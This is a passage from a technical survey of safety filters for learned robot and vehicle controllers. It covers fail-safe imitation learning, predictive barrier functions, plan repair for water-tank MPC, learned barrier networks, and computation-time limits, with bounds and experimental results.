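The filter in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) stores the backup trajectory explicitly. It controls a simulated highway car and divides the possible accelerations into a grid of boxes. A box counts as safe if, after any acceleration in it, the car could still brake or swerve without a collision, even if the other cars moved in the worst way their speed and acceleration limits allow. If the network's command lies in an unsafe box, the filter moves the command to the nearest safe box. If no box is safe, the car follows the backup trajectory stored at the previous step.

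### Flexible robot arms and softened limits

A predictive filter solves an optimization problem much like the expert's, so it saves time only if its problem is simpler. Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues tried a simpler filter in *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Flexible Robots*, using a simulated arm with three joints and two flexible links. The simulator divided each link into ten segments, the MPC expert into three, and the filter into one. The filter also had a shorter planning horizon. The commands came from a network trained with DAgger on 100 expert demonstrations and 500 more collected during training.

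The network with its filter computed commands more than eight times as fast as the expert. Near a wall, the unfiltered network violated constraints, and the filter greatly reduced the number of violations with some loss of accuracy. The filter also changed the imitation-trained network's commands less than it changed those of a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and reduced its performance less. Mamedov and colleagues attribute this to the expert's demonstrations, which already respected the constraints.

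This filter can't guarantee that the safety constraints are met, despite the guarantee mentioned in the paper's abstract, because its limits on the wall, the ground and the joints are soft. The command it returns may still lead to a violation, and the filter did not remove all of the reinforcement learning controller's violations. When the links were 10% less stiff than in the model, even the MPC expert violated constraints a few times, and the unfiltered network's violations doubled.

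The spacecraft filter also has a slack variable, but it relaxes the condition on progress toward the target. An engineer who reads that a filter "uses slack" should check which condition the slack relaxes.

### Repairing a plan that breaks the limits

Some networks output a whole plan instead of one command. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* restores the feasibility of such a plan, meaning that it changes the plan until it satisfies every constraint. The example is a pair of connected water tanks, whose levels must stay between 0.1 and 30 cm. The network proposes the next ten pump voltages, and the correction works as follows:

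1. Simulate the plan with the full nonlinear model to predict the water levels.
2. Calculate how each predicted level would respond to small changes in the voltages.
3. Using these linear responses, find the smallest change to the voltages and levels that satisfies all the limits. This is a convex problem, so a solver can find its best solution reliably.
4. Simulate the new plan with the full model. If it still breaks a limit, start again from the new plan.

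Near a feasible plan that meets a regularity condition, each repetition roughly squares the remaining distance d to the set of feasible plans:

d_next ≤ K·d²

With K = 1, a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. The theorem does not apply if the network's plan starts too far away, because the linear responses may then be misleading. The network's error therefore still matters, but only because it determines where the repair starts.

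The network's plans satisfied the constraints for only 38.56% of 6,372 states for which the MPC had a solution. After at most ten corrections, the plans satisfied them for 99.92% of the states, leaving about five failures. The largest violation fell from 2.45 to about 0.00001. The network had trained on these states, so results might be worse on new ones.

A feasible plan can still be a bad one. It might keep the water within its limits forever without bringing it to the target level. The paper's stability theorem therefore limits how much more the corrected plan may cost than the best plan. Let V be the cost of the best plan from the current state. If the extra cost is at most η times the squared distance from the target plus a constant β, then, with η small enough, the remaining cost shrinks according to

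V_next ≤ ρV + β, with ρ < 1

For example, with ρ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, V eventually falls to 1 or less. With β = 0, the tanks reach the target exactly.

The theorem requires the cost bound to hold in every state of a region. The paper divides the region into pieces and estimates the corrected plan's cost in each from 165 random samples. This gives 99% confidence, for each piece, that the bound holds in at least 95% of its states. The other states could include ones that the tanks visit repeatedly so, as the paper states, this certificate does not by itself prove stability.

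### Why the filter should be present during training

Geiger and Straehle use a small highway example to show how training a network without a filter and adding the filter at the end can go wrong. The demonstrator always drives in lane at a constant distance from the car in front. At each step, the imitator has a small probability δ of drifting closer, and one step later it gets dangerously close. It has learned to return to its normal position from there.

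A filter added later keeps the car out of the dangerous state, so the only safe action left is to pull onto the shoulder. The network was never on the shoulder in training, and the car stays there for the rest of the run. The filter prevents the collision but also blocks the recovery route the network had learned.

With δ = 0.001, the car spends the following number of steps away from its normal position. The last column is an upper bound for a network trained with the filter, if it imitates the demonstrator as closely as the unfiltered network does:

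| Length of run | No filter | Filter added after training | Filter also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.2 | about 5 | at most 0.6 |
| 1,000 steps | 2 | about 370 | at most 6 |

The general result has the same pattern. Let ε be half the sum of the differences between how often the demonstrator and the imitator take each action in each state. Let c_max be the largest cost of one step and T the number of steps. If the filter is present in training, ε describes the behavior of the filtered network itself. Its share of time in the various states differs from the demonstrator's by at most 2ε in total, so its cost differs by at most

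2εT·c_max

If engineers add the filter only afterward, ε describes a controller that never runs. In the worst case, the difference is then at least a constant times

min(εT², T)·c_max

T is squared for the same reason as in Ross and Bagnell's bound for behavior cloning, with the filter's interventions in place of the network's mistakes. There is also an upper bound of 4εT²·c_max/ν, where ν is the share of time the demonstrator spends in its rarest state.

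These bounds assume finitely many states and actions, a demonstrator that is always safe, and a filter that never changes an action the demonstrator would take. The linear bound also takes ε as given. Training through a filter may be harder, for instance because the filter's output can change abruptly. This could make ε larger.

In practice, the difference between training with a filter and adding one afterwards can be small. Geiger and Straehle trained imitators on about 1,500 recorded car trajectories. Without a filter, 11 to 13% of runs ended in a crash or off the road, but none did with a filter, even when it was added only after training. The average position error over four seconds was 0.58 to 0.59 for the better version trained with the filter and 0.59 to 0.60 when the filter was added later. Four seconds is little time for quadratic error growth to show, and the other cars followed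 their recorded paths regardless of what the imitator did. The test supports filtering much more clearly than it supports filtering during training.

### The argument for a permissive filter

A filter can also reduce performance by intervening too often. The theorem of Oh and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that a perfect filter avoids this loss in reinforcement learning when every command passes through it during training. The filter is then effectively part of the machine, and the controller learns to perform as well as possible with the filter in place. The filter doesn't limit that performance, because the best safe controller never uses the commands that a perfect filter blocks.

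A stricter filter also blocks commands that the best controller would use, and training cannot make them available again. The tool's more cautious barrier, based on braking at 1.5 m/s², has this effect. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training and running the controller with the most permissive filter available.

They tested this with a simulated car, on one task that rewarded driving fast along a circle and another that rewarded reaching a goal. With a filter that checked a backup maneuver before accepting each command, the car had no violations in five training runs per task. Its final reward was at least as high as without a filter, and clearly higher on the circle task, probably because the filter kept the car from wasting training time driving into the walls.

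The theorem does not cover imitation, where the network copies an expert and may receive no reward, but it is consistent with Geiger and Straehle's advice to have the filter present in training. The harder objection is that a perfectly permissive filter leaves no reserve for modeling errors. It lets the tool reach the last point from which full braking can still stop it in time, so the tool will overshoot the limit if the brakes are even slightly weaker than modeled. On a real machine, the most permissive filter that is still safe has to include a margin for the model's error.

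### Recovering from a violation

A gust of wind or a worn brake can push a machine to a state from which no plan satisfies the limits. Like an MPC with hard limits, the basic predictive filter then returns no command. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive barrier method solves two optimizations instead:

1. Find the plan with the smallest weighted sum of slacks, which is their barrier value, h_PB.
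2. Allow exactly the slacks from that plan, and search for the plan whose first command is closest to the network's proposal.

If a safe plan exists, all the slacks are zero and the method behaves like an ordinary predictive filter with slightly tightened limits. Otherwise, it may deviate from the network's intended command, but it does not increase the planned violation to follow that command more closely.

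Softening the limits would not by itself ensure recovery. Suppose a plan exceeds its limits by 0, 3, 2 and 0 mm at successive steps. One step later, the rest of the plan exceeds them by 3, 2 and 0 mm, so the total is still 5 mm. Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for later steps, say by 1 mm per step. As each planned state comes one step closer, its limit loosens by 1 mm, so the excesses fall to 2, 1 and 0 mm and the total drops from 5 mm to 3 mm.

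This handles the planned states before the last one. For a plan that can't reach the terminal region in time, the method uses a second, simpler barrier function, which must already be known near that region. The backup controller reduces this function at every step. The theorem shows that if the final slack has a large enough weight, h_PB is itself a valid barrier function, and the method drives its value to zero.

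Recovery works only from states where h_PB is below a certain level, and only if the model is accurate and no disturbance keeps pushing the machine out. Raising the weight on the final slack enlarges this set of states. The theorem does not limit how severe the initial violation can be, so it is more useful for a car that has drifted out of its lane than for a gripper that has already cracked a part.

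### Replacing the barrier with a network

Two optimizations per step can take too long. Didier and colleagues therefore calculated h_PB in advance for millions of states and trained a network ĥ to approximate it. At run time, their filter looks only one step ahead:

1. Find the largest decrease in ĥ that any permitted command can achieve.
2. Among the commands that achieve it, choose the one closest to the proposal.

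Suppose the network's value is never wrong by more than ε. The filter compares two values, one now and one a step later, so the largest decrease in ĥ may be 2ε smaller than the decrease available in the true h_PB. Converting the achieved decrease in ĥ back into a decrease in h_PB can lose another 2ε. The result is

h_PB(next) ≤ h_PB(now) − γ(distance to the safe set) + 4ε

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Far from the safe set, γ exceeds 4ε and the system moves back. Close to it, the errors may cancel the remaining decrease. For sufficiently small ε, the theorem guarantees convergence to a neighborhood of the safe set, and to the set itself if ε is zero.

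The neighborhood can be much larger than ε. Suppose h_PB is the distance to the safe set in millimeters, and the exact method removes a tenth of it per step. With ε = 0.05 mm, the next distance is at most 0.9 times the current one plus 0.2 mm, which guarantees only that the system ends up within 2 mm of the safe set, or 40ε. If the exact method halved the distance at each step, the bound would be 0.4 mm. The tightening places the safe set inside the real limits, so the system can still satisfy those limits if the neighborhood is small enough.

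Didier and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that had to stay within 2 m of a center line. The ordinary controller was deliberately unstable, and some runs started outside the lane. The network learned the barrier from almost 11 million examples in about four hours. Using this barrier, the filter brought the car back from outside the lane.

Networks from earlier in training had larger errors and did worse. With a large enough error, the car no longer returned to within its limits, even after 100 seconds. The study measured the average error over the training data, but the theorem depends on the largest error in any relevant state. The experiment therefore does not give the size of the neighborhood.

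A flat barrier causes needless interventions. The true h_PB is zero everywhere in the safe set, so a tiny positive error makes a safe state look unsafe. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, give the function negative values inside the set. These values measure how far the best plan stays from the nearest limit, so a small error deep inside the set no longer changes the sign.

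Their filter can then approve most safe commands with one evaluation of the network. If ĥ is zero or less in the predicted next state, the command passes without optimization. Otherwise the filter calculates the largest possible decrease but may require only a chosen fraction of it, which leaves more freedom to follow the proposed command. Didier and Zeilinger also extend the stability result to outside disturbances. However, if ĥ can be wrong by ε, the quick check may still approve a next state whose true value is as high as ε.

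The set-based method from 2025 described earlier has the same limitation, since it too guarantees only convergence to a neighborhood of the safe set.

### Filters that fail or finish too late

An exact filter prevents the network's errors from affecting safety, but a learned filter has approximation errors of its own. Oh and colleagues compared two filters that used the same learned backup maneuver. One relied on a network's estimate of whether the current state was safe and allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. The other simulated the proposed command followed by the backup maneuver until the car was in a known safe state, such as standing still, and allowed no violations.

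The comparison suggests using networks to propose backup maneuvers and a simulation to check them. A bad maneuver then leads to an unnecessary stop instead of a collision. But the check depends on the accuracy of its model, and the filter presumably had a nearly perfect model here because the benchmark is itself a simulation.

An exact filter can also have no solution. Meinert and colleagues ran a version of their MPC that constrained only the spacecraft's position, without the stopping-distance barrier. This controller reached a state in which no plan could satisfy both the sphere and thruster limits. A filter with the same constraint would fail the same way, however good the network was.

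Timing is the most common reason for using a learned controller, so a slow filter defeats the purpose. The simulations on desktop-class computers gave these average times:

| System | Time between commands | Exact method | Method with a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 100 ms | 14.3 ms | 5.8 ms |
| Water tanks | 1,400 ms | 140 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Car with predictive barrier | 50 ms | 176.5 ms | 5.3 ms |

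The exact method for the car was too slow even in its best case, which took 72.5 ms. For the spacecraft, the average is misleading because the MPC expert's slowest computation took 125.4 ms, longer than the 100 ms between commands. The filtered network never took more than 17.8 ms. On a small microcontroller, it took 28.1 ms on average and 32.8 ms at most, which is still fast enough for the spacecraft. The tool needs a command every 10 ms and would travel 11 mm during an average computation.

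If a predictive filter misses its deadline, the machine can carry out the next command in its stored backup trajectory. This is safe as long as the machine has moved as the model predicted. A one-step filter stores no backup trajectory, so its designers have to supply a separate fallback, such as full braking, and show that it is safe from every state in which the filter might fail.
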